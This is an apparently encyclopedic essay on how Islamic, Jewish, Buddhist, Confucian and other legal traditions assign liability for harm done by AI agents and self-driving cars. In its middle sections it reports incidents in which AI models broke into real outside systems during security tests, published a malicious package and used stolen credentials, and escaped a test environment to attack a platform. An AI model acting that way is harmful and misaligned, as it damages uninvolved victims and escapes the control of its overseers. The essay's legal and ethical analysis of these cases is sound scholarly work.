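# Religious and non-Western legal traditions on machine accountability and agency

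## The question of who answers when a machine does harm

Legal and religious traditions have long had rules for harm caused by someone or something other than an ordinary adult, such as an ox that gores a neighbour, a slave who injures a stranger, or an agent who oversteps his instructions. Muslim jurists, rabbis, Hindu and Chinese legal scholars, Buddhist monks and village elders worked out these rules over many centuries. Some of their successors now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and act on the world through software or machinery. An AI agent resembles the ox in some respects and the slave or the hired agent in others, and the comparison a jurist picks largely determines who answers for the damage.

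Answering for harm can mean compensating the victim, being punished by an authority, or deserving moral blame, whether or not anyone collects money or passes sentence. People are often answerable in one of these senses but not another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may owe damages but deserve no blame. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses may owe the neighbour nothing, yet he deserves both prison and blame. Religious law often separates these senses more carefully than everyday speech does. The Quran (4:92) requires a person who kills a believer by mistake to compensate the family, and separately to free a slave or, failing that, to fast for two months, which is a matter between the killer and God.

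The best-known death involving a self-driving car shows the same division between payment, punishment and blame. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Uber settled privately with her family. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver who was supposed to be watching the road, with negligent homicide. They accepted a guilty plea to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). A county prosecutor had already found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. People can reasonably disagree about how to divide the blame. Federal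 safety investigators named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the main cause but listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing causes, Motor Authority reported.

### The responsibility gap

Vasquez was in the car and had a brake pedal. Cases are harder when an autonomous system does harm and no human seems fairly to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004).

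The argument starts from the premise that people can justly answer for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, we can use this condition to decide who is responsible. The maker specifies how the device will behave and, in effect, transfers control to the user through the operating manual. A user who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because the accepted use of candles doesn't include explosions.

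A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower lift whose software keeps adapting to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the software had changed its own settings since delivery, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. In another example, a robot pet learns by experiment that galloping saves battery power, and it gallops into a small child. The maker did not program it to gallop, and the parents had only switched it on.

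Matthias's examples rest on an account of how programmers gradually lose control over their machines. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can find and fix any error. The designer of a neural network, a program that stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, can only test it from outside. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces control further, because a machine that learns this way on the job must sometimes make mistakes in order to improve, and its designer has to allow them. Matthias thinks modern societies will not give up such machines, so they must either hold people responsible for things they could not control, which is unjust, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

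He treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The two differ in one of his own examples. If a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay, nobody is at fault, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. Courts have many rules that assign a loss without assigning blame. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that modern law normally traces harm by an object back to a person, through product liability or through strict liability (liability without fault) for the owners of animals, and treats any remaining harm as an "act of god". A legislature can decide who pays for the lift's mistake, but it cannot make that person blameworthy by statute. Punishment falls between the two, because serious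 crimes usually require a guilty mind but lawmakers can and do create offences that need none.

The claim about control also has a weak point. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but treats this as a separate issue. Many lawyers consider it the main issue. They ask whether the company could foresee this kind of harm when it put the machine into use, and care little about whether it could foresee the specific delay on a given floor.

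### A taxi and a break-in

Two cases make these questions concrete. In the taxi case, suppose a driverless car kills a pedestrian while carrying a passenger who chose only the destination. Engineers find no broken part. The driving software, which learned from millions of miles of road, misjudged what was in front of it. Unlike in the Tempe death, nobody sits behind the wheel with a duty to watch, which was the role of the only person the Arizona court punished.

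In the break-in case, someone gives an AI agent a lawful task, and while carrying it out the agent breaks into a stranger's computer system.

| Role | The taxi case | The break-in case |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The company that built the car and trained its driving software | The company that trained the AI model |
| Owner | The taxi company, or a private buyer who rents the car out | Usually the same AI company, which sells access and keeps the model |
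| Operator | The taxi company, with any staff who supervise the cars remotely | Whoever runs the agent and decides which systems it can reach |
| User | The passenger | The person who sets the task |
| Victim | The pedestrian | The stranger whose system the agent enters |

Alexander and colleagues found that the law treats AI as an object, not a bearer of rights and duties, everywhere it has ruled on the matter.

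In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four occasions on which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. They did not specify which machines were out of bounds.

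Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It wrote in its reasoning that the company it had found was real, but assumed that the exercise included it and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. In most reruns from earlier points in the record, it continued. Anthropic has examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less closely than the others.

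Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) placed the first three incidents closer to operational failure than to a failure in the models, because the models had received false information. By September the company also saw two faults in the models themselves. It called one "biased reasoning", a tendency to read the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and the other "recklessness", a willingness to keep going even when this could do harm. The best evidence came from replaying the Mythos 5 run with altered information. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unmistakable proof stopped it. The revised account matters a good deal in any tradition that asks what an owner knew about an animal's temper, since the models can be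 compared to the animal and the operational failures to a gap in its fence.

In these incidents, Anthropic held most of the roles in the table. It made and owned the models and set the task, while its partner Irregular built the test environment. The victims were outside organisations. The July account includes a promise to go about the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commitment is welcome, but it does not settle who compensates the victims or whether anyone deserves punishment.

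American lawyers are finding punishment the most awkward of the three. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that no human at the AI companies directed a break-in. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to that statute as it stands. In a related incident in July 2026, models from OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a Senate hearing on that incident, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that the published accounts would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

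Others think the gap closes as incidents accumulate. The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance of what its models might do. In Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, though he hesitated to push the comparison too far. California has made the same argument in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts these claims, Matthias's manufacturer loses its best excuse, at least for this kind of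 machine. The civil penalties the state wants are closer to punishment than to compensation, even though a civil court would impose them.

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### The traditions and their authorities

Writers often group the traditions outside modern European and American law as "non-Western". The label is loose, because Jewish and Christian law helped to form Western law. Medieval church courts shaped its rules on marriage, contract and procedure, and the Hebrew Bible supplied some of its examples. Until 1846, an English rule called deodand allowed the confiscation of a thing that had killed someone, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone compared it to the law in Exodus on an ox that gores someone to death. The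 traditions also differ in kind, since some are working legal systems with judges and one is not law at all.

Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, the law that jurists derive from the Quran, the Prophet's example, the consensus of scholars and analogy. Jurists of the main Shia school use reason instead of analogy. Sunni jurists belong to four schools, none of which can overrule the others. Someone with a new question takes it to a mufti, a scholar qualified to give opinions, who looks for a settled case whose reasoning also applies to the question and replies with a fatwa. A fatwa, however weighty, is advice, whereas a judge's ruling binds the parties. Councils such as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah now give collective opinions on technical subjects. Many Muslim-majority states apply fiqh to marriage and inheritance. Fewer, including Saudi Arabia, Iran and, through its civil code,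 Jordan, apply its rules on injury and compensation.

Halakhah, or Jewish law, developed from the Torah through the Mishnah (compiled about 200 CE), the Talmud and later codes. The most widely used code is Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century *Shulchan Arukh*. Halakhah has had no supreme court since antiquity. A rabbi who receives a new question reasons from Talmudic cases and earlier rulings and writes an answer, called a responsum. Its authority depends on the rabbi's standing and on who chooses to follow it. In Israel, rabbinical courts decide marriage and divorce among Jews, while general state law governs injury claims. Elsewhere, rabbinical courts mostly act as arbitrators, and ordinary courts often enforce their awards.

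Confucian ethics is the exception because it is not a legal code and has no body of judges. Its sources are the sayings of Confucius recorded in the *Analects*, the works of Mencius and Xunzi, and two thousand years of commentary. Confucian thinkers approach a new situation by asking what a good parent, official or friend would owe the others involved. No state enforces the answers as such, but they influence families, schools and workplaces across East Asia.

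Imperial Chinese law, by contrast, was codified. The Tang Code of 653 and its successors down to the Qing dynasty listed offences and set a punishment for each. Magistrates tried cases, and higher officials reviewed the grave ones. Where no article fitted, the judge reasoned by analogy from the nearest one. Modern codes replaced this law after the last dynasty fell in 1912, so it is of interest today as a record of how officials weighed intention, accident and rank.

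Classical Hindu law rests on the dharmashastras, together with commentaries and local custom. The dharmashastras are Sanskrit treatises on duty, the best known of which is the *Laws of Manu*. Kings judged with the advice of learned Brahmins, who extended the texts to new cases using rules of interpretation borrowed from the study of ritual. Modern India governs marriage, adoption and inheritance among Hindus largely by statutes from the 1950s and applies general state law to crimes and accidents. Some older ideas survive, most visibly in the legal standing of temple deities.

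The Vinaya, the Buddhist monastic code, binds only monks and nuns. Its texts attribute each rule to a decision the Buddha made about a particular incident, and they discuss the offender's intent at length. The local monastic community rules on breaches in formal meetings. It decides new matters by whether they are closer to what the Buddha allowed or to what he forbade. Thailand backs monastic discipline with a statute and a national council of senior monks.

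Customary law is the set of rules, written or not, that a community treats as binding because of settled practice. Africa, Asia and the Pacific have thousands of such bodies of law, so general statements about them are risky. Elders, chiefs or a village council commonly hear a dispute in public, recall how people settled earlier ones, and look for terms that both families can accept. The force of their decisions varies by country. South Africa's constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is relevant, subject to the constitution and to legislation. A Samoan statute recognises village councils' power to impose fines and work.

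## Who can be held answerable: reason, will and intention

All of these traditions excuse some people, most often small children and the insane, from answering for what they do. Jurists' reasons for excusing them amount to a definition of an answerable agent, which Muslim jurists in particular now apply to AI.

### Legal capacity in fiqh

In fiqh, a person of age and sound mind is answerable before God and the law. Such a person is called a *mukallaf*, a word related to *taklif*, the placing of duties on a person. A mukallaf who breaks a command sins and may face punishment, but a small child who does the same does not sin.

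Whether someone is a mukallaf depends on *ahliyya*, or legal capacity, which has two kinds: the capacity to hold rights and duties, which comes with human life, and the capacity to act validly, which comes with understanding. *The Legal Capacity (Al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective* (Sitiris and Busari, 2024) describes how these develop over a person's life. A foetus can inherit property but cannot receive a gift. A newborn has the full capacity to hold rights and duties but cannot yet act validly. A child enters the stage of discernment at seven, with part of the capacity to act, and gains the rest at maturity. Sleep, forgetfulness and insanity can interrupt the capacity to act.

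Saudi Arabia's *Civil Transactions Law* (Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, 2023) writes these stages into statute. A child under seven is "non-discerning" and cannot make a valid contract. A person gains full capacity at 18 by the Islamic calendar, or about seventeen and a half solar years. In between, a contract wholly to the child's advantage is valid, one wholly to the child's disadvantage is void, and the guardian can ask to cancel any other contract. The classical schools disagree about children's transactions. According to *Hajr, Legal Disability*, a chapter comparing the schools, Shafi'i jurists and those of the main Shia school reject them altogether, while Hanbali jurists let even a non-discerning child buy sweets.

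The International Islamic Fiqh Academy gave the clearest modern account of what the capacity to act requires in Resolution 261, a ruling on mental illness that its council adopted in Doha in May 2025 (*Academy News*, 2025). To have this capacity, a person needs the intellect to comprehend God's address and the physical capability to act on it. The Academy presumes that a mentally ill adult is fully answerable until a competent authority shows otherwise. Someone who can no longer "understand, discern, or control their actions" loses the capacity to act, while someone whose illness only weakens these abilities keeps a reduced capacity. Psychiatrists assess the condition and a judge decides its legal effect.

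### Understanding in halakhah

The corresponding idea in halakhah is *da'at*, which means understanding or settled judgement. The rabbis of the Mishnah treated three classes of people as lacking it: the minor, the mentally incompetent person (*shoteh*), and the person who can neither hear nor speak. Many later authorities hold that deaf people who have learned to communicate do not belong to the third class. A boy leaves minority at 13 and a girl at 12. The Talmud identifies the shoteh by conduct, such as wandering alone at night, sleeping in a graveyard and tearing one's clothes, and gives no medical definition. In his rules on witnesses, Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, widened the class to include anyone whose mind is constantly confused on one subject, even if that person talks sensibly about everything else.

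Under a rule in the Mishnah's tractate Bava Kamma, anyone who injures one of the three must pay, but the three owe nothing if they injure someone else. Maimonides adds that they owe nothing even after the minor grows up or the shoteh recovers, because they lacked da'at at the time of the injury.

Da'at refers to a person's capacity for understanding, not to his intention in a particular act. The same tractate makes a competent adult pay for damage he does in his sleep. He is liable because he has this capacity, even though he intends nothing while asleep.

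### Intention in the Buddhist monastic code

Buddhist teaching focuses on the intention behind each act. In a well-known discourse, the Buddha identifies karma with *cetana*, or intention, and says that a person intends and then acts by body, speech or mind. The Vinaya, the monastic code, applies this principle case by case, most fully in its rule on killing, which expels a monk for life if he intentionally kills a human being. In Dhamma.gift's English translation, *Vinaya Piṭaka*, "intentionally" means that the monk acts "knowing, perceiving, having intended, having decided".

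In several of the cases, a device kills while the monk is somewhere else. If he digs a pit for someone, thinking the person will fall in and die, the digging alone is a minor offence. The offence becomes serious if the victim falls in and feels pain, and if the victim dies, the monk loses his place in the order. The same scale applies if he hides a dagger in a piece of furniture, smears the furniture with poison, weakens it, or sets it beside a cliff.

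The monk need not have a particular victim in mind. If he digs a pit thinking that whatever falls in will die, and a person dies in it, the community expels him. If an animal dies there, he only has to confess. The penalty therefore depends partly on luck, but he must have meant the pit to kill.

A monk who has someone else carry out a killing is responsible for what he ordered and little else. If he sends another monk to kill one man and the messenger kills a different man, the community expels the messenger, but the sender is guilty only of the minor offence of giving the order. If the sender changes his mind but never withdraws the order, and the messenger kills the man he was sent to kill, the community expels both.

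The rule on killing does not cover accidents or the acts of an insane monk. In one of the code's cases, a monk sits down on a chair without noticing a baby under the cloth, and the baby dies. The Buddha does not expel him, but makes it a minor offence from then on to sit down without checking the seat. A company that puts driverless taxis on the road is closer to this monk than to the one with the pit. It may foresee that somebody will die over many millions of miles, but it doesn't intend anyone's death. Under the code, the company's carelessness would be a small fault. Compensation is mostly irrelevant to a code about who may remain a monk, although a later commentary requires a monk to pay for other people's property that he has lost or destroyed.

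### The argument that AI is not answerable

*Kerangka Fiqh Bagi Kecerdasan Buatan Dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026), a Malay-language article, reviews 33 papers on AI that scholars gave to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Doha in May 2025. Nearly all the papers that discuss whether AI can be answerable rely on the same argument, which has five steps when written out in full.

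1. Only a being with reason, free will and moral awareness is answerable.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. So AI systems are not answerable.
4. Harm must not go without a remedy, and the people who make, own and use the system are the only answerable beings involved.
5. So those people answer for the harm.

The argument needs its fourth step to get from the third to the fifth. If an AI system is not answerable, it might be that nobody is, as when lightning burns down a barn, and the fourth step rules this out. Paper 9 in the review supports this step with the legal maxim "harm must be removed" and concludes that whoever benefits from the technology and controls it must be answerable. Writers on Islamic finance reach a similar conclusion for trades that software makes by itself. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* leaves responsibility for them with humans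 or legal entities, on the ground that AI has no ahliyya. Vatican documents also reserve moral agency for human beings.

The argument is unclear about what kind of answerability it covers, and its first step is much more plausible for punishment and blame than for compensation.

### Children and the insane

A child or an insane person lacks full reason, so by the first step neither should be answerable. Every Islamic school follows this rule for punishment. *Hajr, Legal Disability* quotes a tradition that "a child's intentional act is a mistake". A child who kills does not face retribution, and the child's paternal relatives pay the victim's family.

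In property cases, however, *Hajr, Legal Disability* holds that a child or an insane person who destroys someone's goods owes compensation. The victim collects from whatever property the guardian manages for the child or insane person. If there is none, the victim must wait to claim until the child reaches puberty or the insane person recovers. This is because there are two sorts of ruling. Some command or forbid, and these need a person who can understand them. Others attach a legal consequence to an event, whatever the person who caused it understood or intended, and the duty to make good a loss (*daman*) is one of these.

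Sitiris and Busari disagree with the comparative chapter, writing that a child is not responsible for financial damage and that the guardian might be. The chapter's position is stronger because it gives a reason for its rule, and Saudi legislation also allows compensation from the child's property, though only as a last resort. Under the statute translated by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, a supervisor must pay for harm done by a minor unless the supervisor took reasonable care or could not have prevented the harm. If no one else is liable, or the victim cannot collect, the non-discerning child owes an amount set by the court. Under a separate article, a criminal penalty does not affect the amount of compensation.

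Other traditions also exempt children from punishment but differ on compensation. In halakhah, according to Maimonides, the victim receives nothing from the child, even after the child grows up. The Tang Code spared children of seven or under from punishment even for capital crimes. If an adult had incited the child, the magistrate punished the adult, and whoever had received any stolen goods had to compensate the owner.

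So for compensation, the first step of the argument is false in fiqh, because a toddler who lacks moral awareness still owes for a vase he breaks. The toddler, unlike a lift, has a *dhimma*, a notional account in which jurists enter a person's rights and debts. Every human being has one from birth. Ashaari and colleagues report that AI has none, so jurists could not enter a debt against it. A machine also owns nothing to pay a debt with.

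That is a much weaker obstacle than a lack of reason, because a state could remove it. *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a study from Al-Azhar University in Egypt, treats current AI systems as tools without capacity but finds no juristic obstacle to giving them a limited capacity or a financial personality later. The Academy has only recommended a study of legal personality for AI, in Resolution 258.

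Another case in the comparative chapter is closer to everyday use of AI agents. A man owes money, and his creditor tells him to hand it to the creditor's young son. He does, and the boy loses it. The debtor still owes the full sum, even though he followed the creditor's instruction, because the boy could not validly receive the money. The boy owes nothing. A company that hands its payment passwords to an AI agent is in a similar position. By this reasoning, the company bears the loss because the agent lacks capacity, so it cannot use that incapacity as a defence. The analogy is limited because the ruling settles a loss between debtor and creditor and does not deal with harm to a stranger, such as the harm in the break-in case.

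### A system that gives reasons and can refuse

The second step of the argument is that AI has no reason, will or awareness. This was easy to accept when the machine was a lift, but current AI systems explain their choices, answer objections and turn down requests. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack on real accounts, as a jurist would hope a discerning person would, but it did not stop in most of the reruns.

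Functionalists would object. They hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, a view the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing and a wish for it to stop, regardless of what the creature is made of. On this view, a system that takes in reasons, weighs them and acts on them has reason, even if it runs on silicon. The Academy's ruling on mental illness gives functionalists some support, because a psychiatrist who applies it examines only what a patient can understand, discern and control. Functionalists can argue that if those abilities are enough for the patient, they should be enough for the machine.

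One answer is that machines lack the required abilities. Sitiris and Busari argue that robots lack the choice that humans have, because all their decisions come from human programming. This argument fits conventional software better than the learning machines that worried Matthias. Evidence of how models behave is more persuasive. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 could mention the possible harm and still carry on. A patient who described the harm correctly but did not act on that description would fail the control part of the Academy's test. However, this answer holds only for one model at one time, and might not hold for a better one.

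The other answer is that an answerable agent needs a soul or consciousness as well as abilities. Ashaari and colleagues take this view of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could reason and learn across the whole range of human tasks. They accept that it might come to display moral awareness and even self-awareness, but argue that it would still be a human creation without a *ruh* (soul) or taklif, and so could not be a mukallaf.

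Jewish law has an older discussion of an artificial man. The Talmud tells of a sage, Rava, who created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira spoke to him, recognised from his silence that he was artificial, and returned him to dust. In the early eighteenth century Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether such a creature, a golem, could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not, because Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed a being that had even that much use. He also reasoned that destroying it was not murder, because it had not formed inside a human body. This argument about murder depends on the golem's origin, so it would apply equally to a golem that could speak.

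The appeal to a soul is consistent with the Academy's test, since the Academy was writing about human patients and had no need to mention souls. But it changes the argument, because if a machine with reason, will and moral awareness would still not be answerable, the lack of those three things was never the real reason for excluding machines. Citing the machine's lack of taklif does not help, because that is what the argument has to prove. The requirement also cannot simply be that the agent is human, because Muslim theologians hold that the jinn, beings God made from fire, are answerable too.

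A believer can reply that God has addressed humans and jinn but not machines. This reply is coherent, and no advance in AI could refute it. But it gives no reason to anyone who does not accept the revelation, which matters when a jurist wants a rule for people of several faiths.

Requiring consciousness avoids that difficulty but is hard to apply, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Buddhists have little choice but to rely on this requirement. Their teaching denies that anyone has a permanent soul, so they cannot rule out a machine for lacking one. But intention (cetana) belongs to a conscious mind, and the monastic code dates the beginning of a human being from the first appearance of consciousness in the womb. An AI system that is not conscious therefore intends nothing, and its acts carry no karma. If it is conscious, the Buddhist case against holding it answerable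 is much weaker than the Islamic one.

### The 33 Doha papers

The review by Ashaari and colleagues is the best available picture of how Muslim jurists as a group see these questions, but it is easy to read too much into it. It is a narrative review, so it summarises and groups papers without the strict protocol of a systematic review. The organisers set AI as a theme and let the contributors, who came from 20 countries, choose their own issues. The reviewers sorted the papers under five headings, and a paper could appear under more than one. Eight papers deal with capacity, six with responsibility, seven with compensation, seven with robots that imitate God's creation, and two with technology that alters it.

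The review places only 23 of the 33 papers under any heading. Its finding that all the authors agree on capacity therefore rests on eight papers, with some support from the papers on responsibility. Irwan Mohd Subri, one of the reviewers, also wrote one of the 33.

Those eight papers all conclude that AI is not a mukallaf, because it lacks sound reason, free will and moral awareness. They differ in how far they leave the matter open. The reviewers call paper 1, by the Egyptian jurist Shawki Allam, very firm, and find four others at least somewhat flexible or moderate in approach. Paper 25, by Muhammad Akram Laldin of Malaysia, goes furthest. It sets out three options:

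- AI has no legal capacity of any kind.
- AI has a limited capacity to hold rights and duties.
- AI could attain the capacity to act validly in certain contexts.

The second and third options would matter mainly in commerce. An AI system might manage property or carry out automated contracts with legal effect, but the law would not recognise it in matters that require intention and moral awareness. The paper combines this with what the reviewers call layered responsibility, in which the system's creators, owners, users and programmers all remain answerable, so a company could not shift blame onto its software even under the most open of the eight papers' proposals.

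The reviewers mainly criticize most of the papers for discussing "AI" without separating narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI. They accept that narrow systems such as spam filters and basic chatbots lack capacity, and treat general AI as a matter for philosophy and speculation about the future. The papers did need a distinction, but this one leaves out the systems that now cause the trouble. An agent that can break into a company's database does more than a spam filter, and it already exists. Sorting systems by the abilities in the Academy's own test would have been more useful, since a system can understand a good deal and still have poor control.

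The six papers on responsibility deal mostly with professions. A mufti answers for a wrong fatwa that software helped to produce, and a fatwa issued by an AI system without human supervision is invalid. Doctors and hospitals answer for errors in diagnosis or surgery, though paper 11 limits this to cases of negligence. Paper 20 cautiously proposes legal personality for AI but still requires an identifiable person or institution to answer for it.

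On compensation, the seven papers agree that a victim must have a remedy and that humans must pay in proportion to their control and involvement. The reviewers conclude that the existing rules on possession, cause and contract terms are enough for this, without a new theory. The papers agree less about who pays. In several, including papers 1 and 6, the manufacturer pays if the system was defective, and the owner, operator or user pays if someone used it carelessly. Papers 4 and 7 instead compare AI to a riding animal, so whoever owns or controls it pays for the damage it does.

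The difference would decide the taxi case. If the software's misjudgement counts as a defect, the maker is liable under paper 6. If it does not, because no existing software would have done better, and the taxi company was careful, neither branch of paper 6 applies and the pedestrian's family has nobody to claim from. The animal comparison gives them a claim against the taxi company without an inquiry into the software. In the break-in case, whoever was running the agent would be answerable under the animal comparison, while the company that trained the model would be answerable under the defect test if the model's recklessness counts as a defect. The choice makes little difference when one company both trains and runs the model, as Anthropic did, but it will matter when a business runs a model bought from someone else.

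Papers 26 and 32 question whether money is adequate compensation. The loss of privacy or reputation, or unjust treatment by an algorithm, is hard to price, and both papers suggest that compensation should also take account of human dignity. Neither proposes a way to measure it.

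## Acting through a tool: direct and indirect causes of harm

King Hui of Liang was proud of how he dealt with famine. When the harvest failed in one region, he moved people out and grain in, and he asked Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, why his population still did not grow. Mencius told him that his dogs and pigs were eating food fit for people while the poor starved by the roads and the granaries stayed shut. The king blamed the bad year for the deaths. Mencius asked how this differed from stabbing a man and then saying "It was not I; it was the weapon" (*Liang Hui Wang I*, the opening chapter of the *Mencius*, translated by James Legge).

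Mencius compares a king who blames famine deaths on a bad year to a killer who blames his spear, but a lawyer would keep the two excuses apart. A spear does nothing until somebody thrusts it, so the killer's excuse is absurd. The king did not cause the harvest to fail, but he was at fault for leaving people exposed to the famine when he had grain to give them. Mencius could treat both as killing because he was assigning blame and trying to get the granaries opened, not working out who owed what to the bereaved. Deciding who pays for harm done by an AI system requires knowing whether the system is more like the spear or the bad year. Muslim jurists and rabbis both built much of their law of damage on this distinction between direct and indirect causes.

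### Direct and indirect causes in fiqh

Muslim jurists call the person whose own act does the harm the *mubashir*, or direct cause, and the person who sets up the conditions for it the *mutasabbib*, or indirect cause. One person can be both. If a man cuts the cord of a hanging lamp and the lamp smashes on the floor, he is the direct cause of damage to the cord and the indirect cause of damage to the lamp. The example comes from *Wrongful Appropriation and Destruction*, a book of the Majalla, the civil code that Ottoman jurists compiled from the teaching of the Hanafi school between 1869 and 1876. The Majalla still applies in Jordan wherever the newer civil code does not conflict with it.

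A person who directly causes harm must pay for it, whether or not he meant any harm. Article 92 of the *Ottoman Civil Code* (an English version based on C. A. Hooper's translation) states this as a general maxim. Later articles apply it to a man who slips and falls on someone's property, and to one who destroys another person's goods believing they are his own.

Jurists usually say that someone who causes harm indirectly is liable only for a transgression, but the Majalla gives two different tests. Under Article 93 he is liable only if he acted intentionally, while Article 924 requires only that he acted without justification. The results differ if a man digs a well in the public road without permission, meaning no harm, and an animal falls in. He must pay for the animal under Article 924 but not under Article 93. If he digs the well on his own land, he owes nothing, because Article 91 rules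 out compensation for harm caused by a lawful act.

A hunting case helps reconcile the two articles. A huntsman's shot startles an animal, which bolts and breaks its leg. He owes nothing if he was only hunting, but he must pay if he fired to frighten it. A bad intention can therefore make a lawful act wrongful, while an act that is already wrongful creates liability without one. So "transgression" is the better word for the general rule, and a judge who read Article 93 alone would wrongly excuse the man who dug up the road.

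When one person causes a loss directly and another causes it indirectly, the person who caused it directly normally bears the whole loss. In the example attached to Article 90, one man digs a well in the road and another makes a third person's animal fall into it. The man who drove the animal in must pay. The digger owes nothing because, under Article 925, somebody else's voluntary act came between the digging and the loss. Under Article 94, nobody is liable for what animals do of their own accord, though this rule has large exceptions.

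Jordan's Civil Code of 1976 keeps this structure. In *Objective Liability in the Jordanian Civil Code and Islamic Jurisprudence*, Al-Hiari, Fayyad and colleagues (2026) explain that Article 257 makes the direct cause liable without further conditions. The indirect cause is liable if he transgressed, if he intended the harm, or if his act was "conducive to the harm". Many Jordanian scholars think this last ground is redundant, since every claim already requires a causal link. Al-Hiari and colleagues defend it as a form of liability without fault, covering damage that follows inevitably from an act. They suggest that judges could apply it to harm done by AI until the legislature provides something better.

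It probably wouldn't help much on that reading, because in the difficult AI cases the harm did not look inevitable to anybody. Their proposed redraft of the article changes the test to whether the act was "likely to lead to harm", which would cover many more of these cases.

### The man thrown to the whale

In *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Sa'eid Farhan, a mufti at Jordan's state fatwa body, the Iftaa Department, applies these rules to machines. Farhan asks who is liable when a self-driving car kills somebody. The company that programmed the car appears to be an indirect cause. The direct cause is a machine, which the usual rule would hold liable for the loss.

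Farhan draws his answer from two old cases. In the first, a man throws his victim from a height, and a second man cuts the falling victim in two with a sword. The swordsman is liable, as the usual rule requires. In the second, a man throws his victim into water deep enough to drown him, but a whale swallows the victim first. The thrower is liable because a whale cannot be held accountable. Farhan takes the whale case from a work by the Hanbali jurist Ibn al-Najjar. He compares the machine to the whale because both lack ahliyya (legal capacity) and neither is subject to taklif (legal obligation), so liability returns to the human who set events in motion.

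The whale is a good analogy for deciding that liability should not end with the machine, but Farhan's reason is too broad. A small child is not subject to taklif (legal and religious responsibility) either, yet still owes compensation for a broken vase. The whale and the machine differ from the child because they have no dhimma, the legal capacity to hold a debt.

The analogy is weaker as a guide to which humans should be liable. The thrower's act was already deadly. The man would have drowned without the whale, so the whale changed only the manner of his death. A taxi company that sends out a well-tested car has done nothing comparable. An engineer who releases a car knowing that it often fails to see pedestrians is much closer to the thrower. The case supports holding someone liable for wrongfully putting another person in danger, but gives little support for holding a careful operator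 liable.

It could also help AI companies avoid liability. The swordsman relieves the thrower of liability because he is a person who can answer for the killing himself. If a legislature gave AI systems some legal capacity of their own, as a few of the Doha papers contemplate, a company could argue that its system was now like the swordsman rather than the whale. To keep the company liable, the legislature would have to say so expressly, because the old causal rule would otherwise support the company's argument.

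### An independent entity or a mere tool

Farhan describes the machine inconsistently. In discussing crime, he insists that a robot is "an independent entity" able to make certain decisions, rather than a tool in the conventional sense. But in his account of compensation, liability falls on the operator or the programmer, and "the machine is considered a mere tool".

For compensation, he relies on a rule of the Jordanian Civil Code that anyone who harms another, even someone who lacks discernment, must compensate for the damage. He cites it as Article 265, but Al-Hiari and colleagues correctly number it 256. The rule makes whoever did the harm liable, so liability depends on which of the two descriptions of the machine is accepted.

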